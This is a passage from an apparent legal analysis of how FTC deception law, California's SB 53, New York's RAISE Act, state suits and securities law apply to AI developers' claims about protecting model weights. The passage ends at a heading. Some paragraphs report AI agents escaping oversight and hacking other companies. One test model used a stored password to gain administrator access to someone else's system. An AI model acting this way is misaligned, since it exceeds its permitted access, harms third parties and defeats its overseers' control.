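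This argument could help the FTC bring a case, but the case would protect buyers rather than bystanders. The agency would have to show that the developer's reputation was likely to influence people choosing a model. The harm to the nurse, however severe, would not prove that. If buyers cared only about price and performance, the argument would fail even if the public had been badly misled.

An order that the FTC won on behalf of buyers could also protect everyone else. If the order required regular outside security reviews, as the Microsoft Passport settlement did, the developer's weights would be harder to steal. That would benefit bystanders, much as the Henry Schein case stood to benefit dentists' patients. But the FTC could win such an order only if it first found customers whom the developer's false claim was likely to affect.

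The January 2025 FTC staff post gives some support to a narrow view of the agency's role. The staff wrote that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns" and that the agency looks at AI through its consumer protection and competition mission. A developer could cite the post if the FTC based a case mainly on the danger that a stolen model might help someone build a weapon.

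The same post describes cases in which the FTC protected people who had not relied on any sales claim. In one, the agency alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition that wrongly marked shoppers as shoplifters. In another, it shut down MyEx.com, a website that posted people's intimate images without their consent and charged them to remove the images. The people in those images had not chosen to use the website, yet the FTC staff called them consumers.

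But the FTC's main charges in both cases were for unfair practices, which do not depend on what anyone believed. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC called unjustified consumer injury the "primary focus" of the Act. An unfairness case would therefore suit the nurse much better than a deception case, since the nurse could not have avoided the attack. A developer would object that the gang caused the harm, but that would not be a complete defence. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel company Wyndham over weak security that hackers had exploited.

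The FTC would still have to show that the developer's poor security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. Its unfairness charge against D-Link failed because it had not identified a victim. It would also have to persuade a court that "consumers" includes people harmed by a stolen product they never used. An unfairness claim that met both requirements would hardly depend on the developer's pledge.

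The agency's concerns have probably changed since the staff wrote that post. According to Curi, Ferguson has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. That makes an investigation of risks to the public more likely, but it does not change the elements of deception.

### California's and New York's bans on false statements

California and New York have passed laws that address the public's position more directly, because they ban certain false statements by AI developers whether or not a consumer hears them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

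The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains two bans:

- A frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or about "its management of catastrophic risk".
- A large frontier developer may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

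The ban on false statements about the framework is easier to apply to weights. A large developer's framework must describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", so a false statement that the company follows those practices would fall within the ban. The ban would apply whether the statement appeared in the framework itself, on a podcast or in a letter to a customer.

The broader ban depends on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which can include theft because it covers risks from storing a model as well as from using it. But the risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control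 of its developer or user. The ban would probably cover a false claim that terrorists could not steal a model and use it to design a biological weapon. It might not cover a claim about ordinary extortion gangs, because a gang that directed each step of an attack would be providing the human oversight.

Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". To qualify, the developer must honestly believe the statement and have a sensible basis for it. An executive who sincerely said that the weights were encrypted would have a good defence if the security team had wrongly confirmed it, and a weaker one if the executive had never asked. Legislators added the exception while the bill was going through, according to a California Assembly analysis, and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

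SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which matters as much as the bans. The state can penalise a developer for failing to comply even if it has misled nobody. If a company promised in its framework that two people would approve every access to the weights, then gave an engineer access without both approvals, it could owe a penalty even if it made no further statement. It can weaken the promise by changing its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

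New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost identical bans and the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original RAISE Act covered only false statements that a developer knew were false and made in documents it produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. The amended version covers false statements made anywhere and does not require proof that the developer knew they were false. Legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

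| | Section 5 deception | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the statement matter to a consumer's choice? | Yes | The text does not require it | The text does not require it |
| Does reasonable good faith excuse a false statement? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | Normally none for a first deception | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
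| Who can enforce it? | The FTC | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |

The penalties in both state laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under these provisions. A million dollars is also a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, although a false claim repeated in many places might count as several violations.

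These laws each require developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could discover that someone had copied its weights and have no duty under that part of the definition to report it. A developer can also redact its published framework to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it keeps the full text for five years. An attorney general who obtained the full text could check claims that the public cannot.

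California's and New York's bans on false statements are not limited to advertising, so a developer might challenge them under the First Amendment. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honours, partly because it punished false statements whether or not they caused harm. The states could answer that their bans cover only material falsehoods about serious dangers and exempt honest, reasonable mistakes. No court is known to have ruled on a challenge to either ban.

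### State consumer-protection suits

States also have general laws against deceptive business practices, many of them modelled on Section 5, and state attorneys general have used them against OpenAI. Florida was the first state to sue, in June 2026. In the announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT while hiding serious risks.

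The suits of 14 October were coordinated but separate, each in a state's own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT had been adequately tested for safety, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

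The allegation about testing resembles one about weight security because both concern what a company did out of public view. But a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager has an obvious reason to care whether the company tested it, while the link between stolen weights and that choice is much less direct.

The states also describe harm to people who aren't OpenAI's customers. They say that OpenAI's models hacked other companies, and Idaho warns of a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A court might accept these facts as background to a claim that users were deceived, without deciding whether a false statement to the general public was itself unlawful. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to July's Hugging Face incident.

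California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, comes closer to a case about weight security. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public and users of its services". According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Like a pledge about weights, that assurance concerned the company's internal safeguards, and the alleged victim of the failure was another company. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

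California brought part of the case under its Unfair Competition Law, the statute at issue in *Kasky v. Nike*. Courts applying that law ask whether a practice is likely to deceive members of the public, by which they usually mean the reasonable consumers the company was addressing. The First Amendment limits on commercial speech also apply to state laws. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so a bystander who was merely misled could not sue. The attorney general does not have to show such a loss.

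California's other claim is public nuisance, a much older kind of law that covers harm to a whole community, such as river pollution. The state can prove a nuisance without showing that any customer was deceived. If the courts accept that theory for escaped AI agents, a state could try it against a developer whose carelessness let someone steal a dangerous model, whatever the developer had said about its security.

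## Statements to investors

People who buy shares in an AI developer are legally protected against false statements, independently of the FTC. This protection became relevant to weight security in autumn 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. It priced them at $83 and expected trading to begin on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Before selling them, it had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's business and its risks to potential shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus covers the theft of model weights.

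### Why securities law normally governs a prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, under the Securities Act of 1933. That law requires companies to register most public share offerings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that handled the sale may also have to pay, unless they show that they checked the facts with reasonable care.

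A separate anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements in connection with any purchase or sale of shares, including private ones. It is harder to use because the company must have known the statement was false or been reckless about whether it was true. OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus by early December 2026, but this rule would cover what it tells investors who buy its shares privately. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been public for years and describe their risks in every annual report, although AI models are only part of what they sell.

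Neither customers nor shareholders can sue under Section 5, so shareholders who lost money over a false prospectus would usually have better options than waiting for the FTC to act. The SEC also reviews prospectuses before companies can sell the shares, but it does not vouch for their accuracy. The cover of Anthropic's filing warns that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. A salesperson therefore could not truthfully tell a customer that the SEC had confirmed the company's account of its security.

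### What is material to an investor

In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important given the "total mix" of available information, a test the Supreme Court set out in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). For a possible event, such as a theft, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. Even a small chance that the weights will be stolen could therefore be material if most of the company's value depended on them.

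Under Section 5, a claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. This test often gives the same answer as securities law's test of materiality to investors, because investors care about anything that would drive customers away, but the two can differ.

Suppose a developer falsely says its weights are well protected, and a thief sells a copy to a foreign rival. The rival offers an equally good model at half the price, and the developer cuts its price by 30% to keep its customers. Investors would have wanted to know about the weak security, because the company they bought into now earns much less. An accounting firm that uses the developer's model to draft letters gets the same service for less money. Unless the firm had another reason to care about the weights, knowing the truth would not have changed its choice of supplier.

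Anthropic describes a similar danger from distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that distillation could help competitors launch products at lower cost. That would hurt Anthropic's shareholders, but many of its customers would welcome the lower prices.

A theft of weights might also matter to a customer but not to the developer's investors. For example, a law firm would care if a thief copied the weights of a custom model trained on its confidential files. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 1,900 customers that had each brought in over $1 million in the previous year. Anthropic could lose one of those customers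 without much effect on its share price, provided the theft didn't alarm the others.

Under the "total mix" standard, a warning deep in a prospectus can correct a false impression among investors, because the law expects a reasonable investor to take account of it. The same warning would do little for a customer who saw only a sales page. A developer that told shareholders about weaknesses in its security could therefore satisfy securities law and still deceive its customers.

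### Whether Section 5 protects people who buy investments

Section 5 exempts some businesses, such as banks and airlines, but not companies that sell shares. The FTC originally administered the Securities Act, until Congress created the SEC in 1934. Since then, the FTC has mostly left shares to the SEC, but it has brought many cases over other things people buy as investments.

One of these was *Horizon Corp.* (1981), which the FTC cites in the Deception Statement. Horizon sold undeveloped lots in the American Southwest, often to people with little experience buying land. The Commission found that the company had presented the lots as safe and profitable investments, although buyers had little prospect of reselling them at a profit. It reached a similar decision against another land company, Amrep, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1985. So the FTC can treat someone as a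 consumer even if they buy a product mainly to make money.

A later case, over a development called Sanctuary Belize, is a little closer to weight security. The sellers told buyers that the project had no debt and that all sales revenue went back into construction. A federal judge found these and other claims false in 2020, and an appeals court largely upheld the result in 2022. The claims concerned how the sellers ran their business, which buyers could not easily check, just as an AI developer's customers cannot check how it stores its weights. But the sellers made the claims to sell lots, and a lot would be worth less if the project were left unfinished.

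The FTC came closest to the SEC's jurisdiction in July 2023, when it charged the cryptocurrency platform Celsius with falsely telling customers that their deposits were safe. The SEC sued Celsius the same day, alleging that the company's interest-bearing accounts were unregistered securities. The FTC evidently did not think a product fell outside Section 5 merely because the SEC called it a security. However, Celsius account holders were also customers of a service that the company had advertised to the general public. The company agreed to settle the FTC's charges, so no court had to decide the limits of the FTC's authority.

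None of these cases involved a registered share offering. The FTC would have to argue that a person who bought Anthropic shares was a consumer of a product, and a court might well respond that Congress wrote a separate law for securities. Some courts have reasoned this way about state consumer laws modelled on Section 5. In *Lindner v. Durham Hosiery Mills* (1985), a federal appeals court held that North Carolina's law did not cover securities transactions, partly because the state already regulated them closely. Courts in other states have disagreed, and *Lindner* did not decide what the FTC can do. But because the SEC and private investors can act, the FTC would have little reason to litigate the question over a prospectus.

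### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. When it submitted a confidential draft in June, it published only a short notice, which stated that it was "not an offer to sell securities". Anthropic had filed a third amendment by 17 November, so quotations from the prospectus need to give the version, as with a safety framework.

According to Zhou, Anthropic describes its weights in the prospectus as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. It also says that outsiders have tried to copy or reverse-engineer its models, including by sending them large numbers of systematic queries. Encrypting the stored weights would not prevent someone from copying a model through its answers, so an investigator would have to distinguish such copying from weight theft, although both could help a competitor.

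In the prospectus's most specific passage on weights, Anthropic says that it postponed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. The company did not give the date or identify the model, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Anthropic also warns that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, as EconoTimes reports.

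The company's explanation for the delay describes something it did, so it could be false in a way that a warning about future risks usually could not. If the real reason had been a shortage of chips, investors might have thought the company more careful than it was, and the SEC could check the explanation against internal schedules.

The prospectus also describes security incidents in which four models reached outside computer systems during tests before their release. A configuration error in tests run with an external partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Radar Digital reports that the unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator privileges on someone else's system. Anthropic said that it had notified the people affected and had found no evidence that the models deliberately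 tried to escape human oversight. It also suspended some of its cybersecurity tests. The prospectus does not describe these incidents as thefts of weights.

Anthropic's models now write a large and growing share of its code, and the company also warns that misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Such a vulnerability could help a thief reach the weights, though Anthropic says only that vulnerabilities could be introduced.

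The FTC's inquiry is also a risk for shareholders. On the day the prospectus came out, Curi reported Anthropic's warning about the inquiry's costs.

### SEC v. SolarWinds

The leading case on a false security statement and its audience began with a SolarWinds web page for customers. The company sells software that businesses and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. In 2020 suspected Russian state hackers hid malicious code in updates to its Orion program, and as many as 18,000 customers downloaded them. SolarWinds disclosed the attack that December, and its share price fell sharply.

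In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" posted on the company's website in 2017, the year before it listed its shares. SolarWinds said that it followed a federal cybersecurity framework, developed its software securely, monitored its network, required strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required. The SEC alleged that staff knew otherwise. According to its complaint, the company had routinely given employees administrator rights, and one server's password was "solarwinds123".

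SolarWinds asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that it had written the Security Statement for customers, not investors. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, rejected that argument because the page was on a public website that investors could also read. He allowed the fraud claims based on the page to go ahead, finding that the SEC had adequately alleged that the page's statements about access controls and passwords were misleading.

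He dismissed most of the rest:

- The claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts failed because the company's statements in them were too general.
- The claims over the risk warnings in SolarWinds' SEC filings failed because the company had already told investors that hackers could seriously damage it.
- The claims over its first public reports of the attack failed because the SEC was judging them with hindsight.
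- The claim over accounting controls failed because the law on those controls covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity in general.

The SEC never had to prove its remaining allegations. It reached a settlement in principle with the defendants in July 2025, but dropped the whole case in November and cannot bring the same claims again. The agency said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Engelmayer's ruling is still useful as an argument, but other judges do not have to follow it, and it decided only that the allegations were strong enough to proceed.

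Under the ruling, a claim about weight security on an AI developer's customer page could lead to a securities case as well as an FTC case. If a publicly traded developer falsely told business customers that no single employee could copy its weights, investors could argue that the statement had misled them too. They would still have to show that the statement was material to them and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

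### Whether a prospectus reaches customers

The same reasoning would be much weaker in reverse, as a way to treat statements to investors as representations to consumers. Public availability matters more in securities law because analysts and large investors trade on what a company publishes, so a false statement can raise the share price for every buyer, including those who never saw it. A prospectus is also public, and any customer can read it on the SEC's website, but it has no comparable effect on people who choose a chatbot without reading it.

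Engelmayer's reasoning about materiality is also hard to apply in reverse. He considered the security claims important to investors partly because SolarWinds' customers cared so much about security. But investors have reasons to care about weight theft that customers do not share, such as the loss of a lead over competitors, so a claim's importance to investors is weak evidence that it matters to customers.

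The FTC would also have to consider the prospectus's purpose. Anthropic wrote it to sell shares, and a reasonable customer would understand that. As with testimony, the answer could change if the company used it to sell its products. For example, a bank's purchasing department might ask a developer for its latest SEC filings to check that it will stay in business, and the developer's sales staff might point out the pages on security.

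### Investor documents as evidence in an FTC case

A prospectus that deceived no customers itself could still help to prove that another statement did, by showing what the company knew. The delay to Anthropic's training run suggests that the company thought it needed stronger safeguards before training that model. If a developer had told customers during such a delay that its weights were safe from any attacker, the FTC could compare that claim with the prospectus. The comparison would not be conclusive, since a company might consider its security good enough for its existing models but inadequate for a more dangerous one.

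Investor documents can also show what a company expected at a given date. In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its scaling policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo describes this as a point that could trigger extra safety rules. If those rules included better protection for the weights and the company fell behind, it could not easily claim that the deadline had surprised it. Such evidence might help the FTC prove the dishonesty required to win money for customers.

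Companies also tell investors what might make customers leave. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk, could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to ask for extra contractual protections. According to Zhou, Anthropic also said that an actual or perceived failure to keep foreign state actors from accessing or misusing its technology could cause reputational harm and loss of business. The FTC could cite the second warning as a sign that the company expected weight theft to affect sales. That reading is plausible, but the warning also covers misuse by people who never access the weights, and a company can lose business because a regulator restricts its sales, not only because customers leave. The sales reports and customer surveys behind such a warning would be better evidence than the warning.

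Anthropic said that some of its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already circumvented them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The passage is about safeguards that detect and block misuse of the models, so it does not contradict a claim that the weights are encrypted. A lawyer contrasting it with confident marketing about weight security would have to make that scope clear.

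A developer would reply that the risk factors in its prospectus, which list what could go wrong, prove very little about its actual security. Companies have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because a warning can protect them if shareholders later sue. About 93 pages of Anthropic's filing deal with risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, who notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate but says some parts still matter.

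The reply is persuasive against general warnings, because developers with excellent or terrible security could all truthfully write that hackers might steal their weights. In the SolarWinds case, the company's general warnings were enough to defeat the SEC's claims over its risk disclosures, even though the SEC alleged that staff knew of specific weaknesses. An FTC lawyer who used such a warning to show that a developer's security was poor would be drawing the same inference from even less evidence.

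The reply is much weaker against statements about what has already happened. A company doesn't report a month's delay or a 34-hour intrusion out of habit, and an investigator can ask for the records behind them. Companies can also face penalties for describing a past event as a mere possibility. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay the SEC $4 million after describing its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical, although it knew hackers had already taken gigabytes of its data. If a developer warned investors that someone might steal its weights when someone already had, the warning would be misleading. It would also give the FTC a reason to ask what the company was telling its customers at the time.

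## What a weight-security pledge tells a reasonable reader

The FTC has to decide how reasonable readers would understand a statement about weight security before it can compare the statement with a company's records. This is easy for "we encrypt our model weights", but much harder for a promise full of qualifications or a sales page where the company calls itself "safe" without mentioning weights.

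### Express and implied claims

The FTC takes the meaning of an express claim directly from its words. An implied claim is one that readers reasonably infer from the words. If a developer writes that it encrypts its stored weights, some readers will conclude that an intruder could not get a usable copy. They could be wrong even if the developer does encrypt them, because encrypting stored weights does not protect weights in use.

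To find an implied claim, the FTC starts with the document itself. It considers the whole text, which phrases appear together and the kind of transaction, then asks what net impression they leave. A developer therefore cannot defend a misleading page by showing that each sentence is accurate on its own. The FTC would also struggle to build a case on one confident sentence if an equally visible sentence beside it limits the claim.

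Sometimes a document's text is not clear enough, and the FTC needs outside evidence of how people understand it. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, cites one case decided without such evidence and one that used it. Kraft advertised that it used five ounces of milk in each of its cheese slices, and the Commission found that viewers would wrongly conclude that a slice had as much calcium as the milk. A federal appeals court upheld that finding in 1992 without a survey, because the implied claim was "reasonably clear from the face" of the advertisements. ECM BioFilms claimed that its additive made plastic biodegradable. The Commission used consumer surveys to help show that people expected the plastic to break down within a few years, and another appeals court accepted the surveys in 2017.

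Most readers would take "Criminals can't get near our models" to mean that criminals can't steal them, which makes the pledge closer to Kraft's claim about milk. The FTC would probably need a survey to show that anyone took "enterprise-grade protection" to cover weights, so that phrase is closer to the claim that plastic is biodegradable.

A deceptive practice only has to mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and the FTC has no fixed percentage for what counts as significant. In a 1973 case over Firestone's slogan "The Safe Tire", a survey found that about 15% of people took the slogan to mean that every tyre was free of defects, and a federal appeals court suggested that misleading 10% or 15% of buyers would be enough.

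A survey about weight security would need a comparison group, because some people assume that any large technology company protects its valuable files, whatever its website says. Researchers could show one group the developer's page and another group the same page without the security claim, and count only the difference between the two groups' answers.

The developer may already have researched how consumers understand its products. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* reports that the FTC, in an earlier investigation of OpenAI, asked for documents on the company's efforts to assess this.

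### Five kinds of pledge

Most statements about weight security assert a present fact, claim to meet a named standard, make a promise, express an aim or opinion, or boast. A single document can contain all five kinds.

"We restrict access to our weights" is a statement of present fact. It is false if everyone in the company can copy the weights, and it can mislead even when it is literally true. A developer that let 3,000 of its 4,000 employees copy the weights would be restricting access, but most readers would picture a far smaller group.

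A claim to meet a named standard, such as RAND's security level 3, is false if the company falls short of it. The claim can also mislead if the company meets the standard only on systems that don't hold the weights. If the company wrote the standard itself, it can also mislead readers by changing what the standard requires while keeping the name. When Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 required against insiders, it published the change, but a customer who remembered the older definition could still have thought ASL-3 covered more than it did.

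A promise about future security implies that the company intends to keep it. If the leadership has already decided not to pay for that security, the promise is misleading from the day the company makes it, even though no one can check that day whether the company will follow through.

The FTC generally leaves honest opinions alone if consumers understand whose opinion it is and how far to rely on it. It can act if the speaker does not hold the opinion or misstates the basis for it, or if listeners reasonably take it as a statement of fact. The words "we believe" would not protect an executive who said "we believe our weights are safe from criminal gangs" after reading an internal report that concluded the opposite. Similarly, if Anthropic missed a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, that would be weak evidence of deception, but if it publicly gave itself a false grade, that would be a false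 statement of fact.

Puffery is praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally does not pursue it. "World-class security" is probably puffery on its own. But in a case about a television antenna, the FTC refused to excuse "electronic miracle" as puffery because the seller's other exaggerated claims would lead buyers to take it more seriously. A developer that writes "world-class security" above a list of audits and encryption methods risks similar treatment.

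The FTC also says it looks closely before bringing a case over a cheap product that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie. Some chatbot subscriptions are cheap, and customers renew them every month, but a customer could use a model daily for years without learning anything about how the developer stores its weights. The prospect of repeat business therefore gives developers little incentive to be truthful about weight security.

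### Broken promises and changes of plan

A broken promise can be deceptive, but the Deception Statement does not explain when a company may change a promise, such as an AI developer's promise that two employees must approve every copy of its weights.

If the developer had already decided in January to let senior engineers skip the second approval, the promise was deceptive when the developer made it. The FTC does not normally have to prove what a company intended, but here the promise is itself a claim about what the developer intended to do.

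Suppose the developer meant its pledge and followed it until June, then stopped but left the pledge on its website until September. Anyone who read the page that summer would have thought it described how the company worked. This is the easiest version for the FTC to prove, because the agency needs to show only when the practice stopped and when the page changed.

If the developer instead drops the rule in June and says so prominently the same day, it has probably only changed its plans, since the page was accurate when earlier customers read it. The announcement would not excuse an earlier breach, though. A company that broke its rule in March and rewrote it in April still had a false statement on its website for a month.

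Breaking a lasting promise that customers paid for may be unfair even if it isn't deceptive. The pest-control company Orkin sold treatments with a lifetime guarantee that customers could renew for a fixed annual fee, then raised the fee for more than 200,000 of them. The FTC treated the increase as unfair rather than deceptive, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 1988. Orkin's promise was in its contracts and the extra fees were easy to add up, whereas a safety framework is rarely part of a customer's contract and the harm to customers from a weaker standard for guarding weights would be hard to price.

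A promise to announce changes can be easier to enforce than the promise it accompanies. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, told customers it would notify them if its privacy practices changed. In 2004 the FTC charged it with deception for changing them without notice. If a developer says it will publish every revision of its framework, then stops following one section without saying so, it has broken both the commitment in that section and its promise to publish revisions.

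Developers number and date their frameworks, so a reasonable reader should expect revisions. But Anthropic called its 2023 policy "a public commitment", and a reader could reasonably expect a commitment to last longer than a product plan. The 2026 restructuring does not show that Anthropic was insincere in 2023, since a company can honestly conclude that a promise was a mistake. Internal drafts would be more useful to an investigator because they might show whether a developer was still using a commitment to win customers after deciding to drop it.

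### Two pledges, word by word

In August 2025, xAI stated that it had put in place security sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. Each part of the claim does some work:

- xAI wrote that it had already put the security in place, so a plan to do so later would not make the claim true.
- "Sufficient to stop" is a claim about the result. Good locks that thieves can still get past would fall short.
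- "Motivated" excludes a bored teenager but sets no limit on skill or money, so a reasonable reader would include a well-funded criminal gang.
- "Non-state" leaves out governments. It does not leave out employees, and an engineer who copied the weights to sell them would be a motivated non-state actor too.
- "Critical model information" does not name the weights, but few readers would think that xAI considered them anything less than critical.

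Meta's pledge of February 2025 is much more hedged. If one of its models reached the highest risk level, Meta would protect it from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". "Technically feasible" alone would require every defence that engineers know how to build. The word "and" adds a second test, so Meta could leave out a defence that works but is too expensive, and Meta would presumably decide what counts as too expensive.

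Read with its qualification, Meta's pledge is a promise to consider the available defences and use the affordable ones. Meta would break it by never assessing those defences or by rejecting a cheap, effective one. A theft would be very weak evidence that Meta had broken the pledge. The FTC would have trouble arguing that a reasonable person missed the qualification, because it is in the same sentence as the promise, though a hurried reader might remember only that Meta promised to protect the model.

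### Words that narrow a claim

Most people would take a developer's statement that its security is "designed to stop criminal groups" to mean that the security works against such groups, even though the words literally describe only its purpose. A buyer of a smoke alarm "designed to detect fires" likewise expects it to detect them, and the FTC treats the sale of a product as an implied claim that it is fit for its purpose. The phrase "designed to" allows for an occasional failure, but it would not protect a developer whose own tests showed that ordinary criminals could get in.

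"Commensurate with" ties the level of security to something else, usually the danger the model poses. A pledge of "security commensurate with the risk" sets no minimum level, so an outsider cannot check it. But it implies that the company has assessed the risk and matched its security to the result. That implied claim is false if the company made no assessment, or if its security was weaker than the assessment required.

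An express exclusion of state attackers narrows the claim much more clearly. A theft by Chinese or Russian intelligence officers would not show that the developer lied. But the exclusion can also strengthen the rest of the claim, because a company that names the attackers it cannot stop seems to be saying that it can stop the others. Some cases remain unclear, such as a criminal gang that sells stolen weights to a government. Unless the developer explains which attackers the exclusion covers, the FTC could argue that a reasonable reader would count the gang as criminals rather than state attackers.

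### Confident headlines and careful documents

These qualifications work only if the reader sees them. The FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, and that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

Suppose a developer's page for business customers has the heading "Our models are protected from theft". On page 30 of its safety framework, the developer says its security does not cover theft by state attackers or senior employees. The framework is accurate, but a purchasing manager who reads the sales page has no reason to open it. A sentence directly below the heading, such as "We do not claim to stop attacks by governments", would probably help, but a link in small type at the bottom of the page would probably not help much.

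A developer faces less risk if its only confident sentence about security is inside the framework, with the limits in the next paragraph, because anyone who has read that far is likely to read both. The risk returns when someone in marketing copies the sentence onto a slide without the limits.

### The evidence a developer needs before it speaks

How much evidence a company needs before it makes an objective claim depends on factors the FTC set out in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision and later guidance, including the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing it, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. The Commission wanted POM Wonderful to have two randomised trials before claiming that its juice treated or prevented disease. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company needed a randomised trial, but thought it was enough to require one.

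Security has no equivalent of the randomised trial, but a developer could still do a good deal before claiming that its weights were safe from criminal groups. It would need to specify which attackers it meant and roughly what skill, budget and patience they had. It would have to find every place where the weights exist, including backups and the cloud companies' servers. Then it could hire outside testers with comparable skills and give them months rather than days to attack the real systems. If the claim covered criminals who bribe employees, some testers should start with an employee's access. The developer would fix the weaknesses they found, test again, and repeat the work when its systems changed.

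A SOC 2 report would not be enough to support a pledge that weights are safe from a determined gang, because an auditor who confirms that a company follows its own access rules has not tested whether the gang could get around them. A developer that cites specific evidence, as in "independent tests confirm", also needs to have that evidence. Results that the developer gathers after the FTC's subpoena arrives come too late to support either kind of claim.

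A theft of model weights does not by itself prove that the developer's security claim was false. The claim may have covered only criminals, and the thief may have been a government. The developer may have used every safeguard it claimed to use. Even a claim to resist criminal groups may have had a sound basis when the developer made it, if the thief used a technique then unknown. The FTC said in 2014 that a breach alone does not show a company has broken the law. The main exception is a flat guarantee. If a developer says that no criminal can steal its weights and then one does, the statement was false even if the developer tested its security carefully.

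The absence of a known theft is even weaker evidence that a developer's weights are secure. Perhaps nobody competent has tried to steal them, and because a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, a developer with poor monitoring might not notice the theft.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

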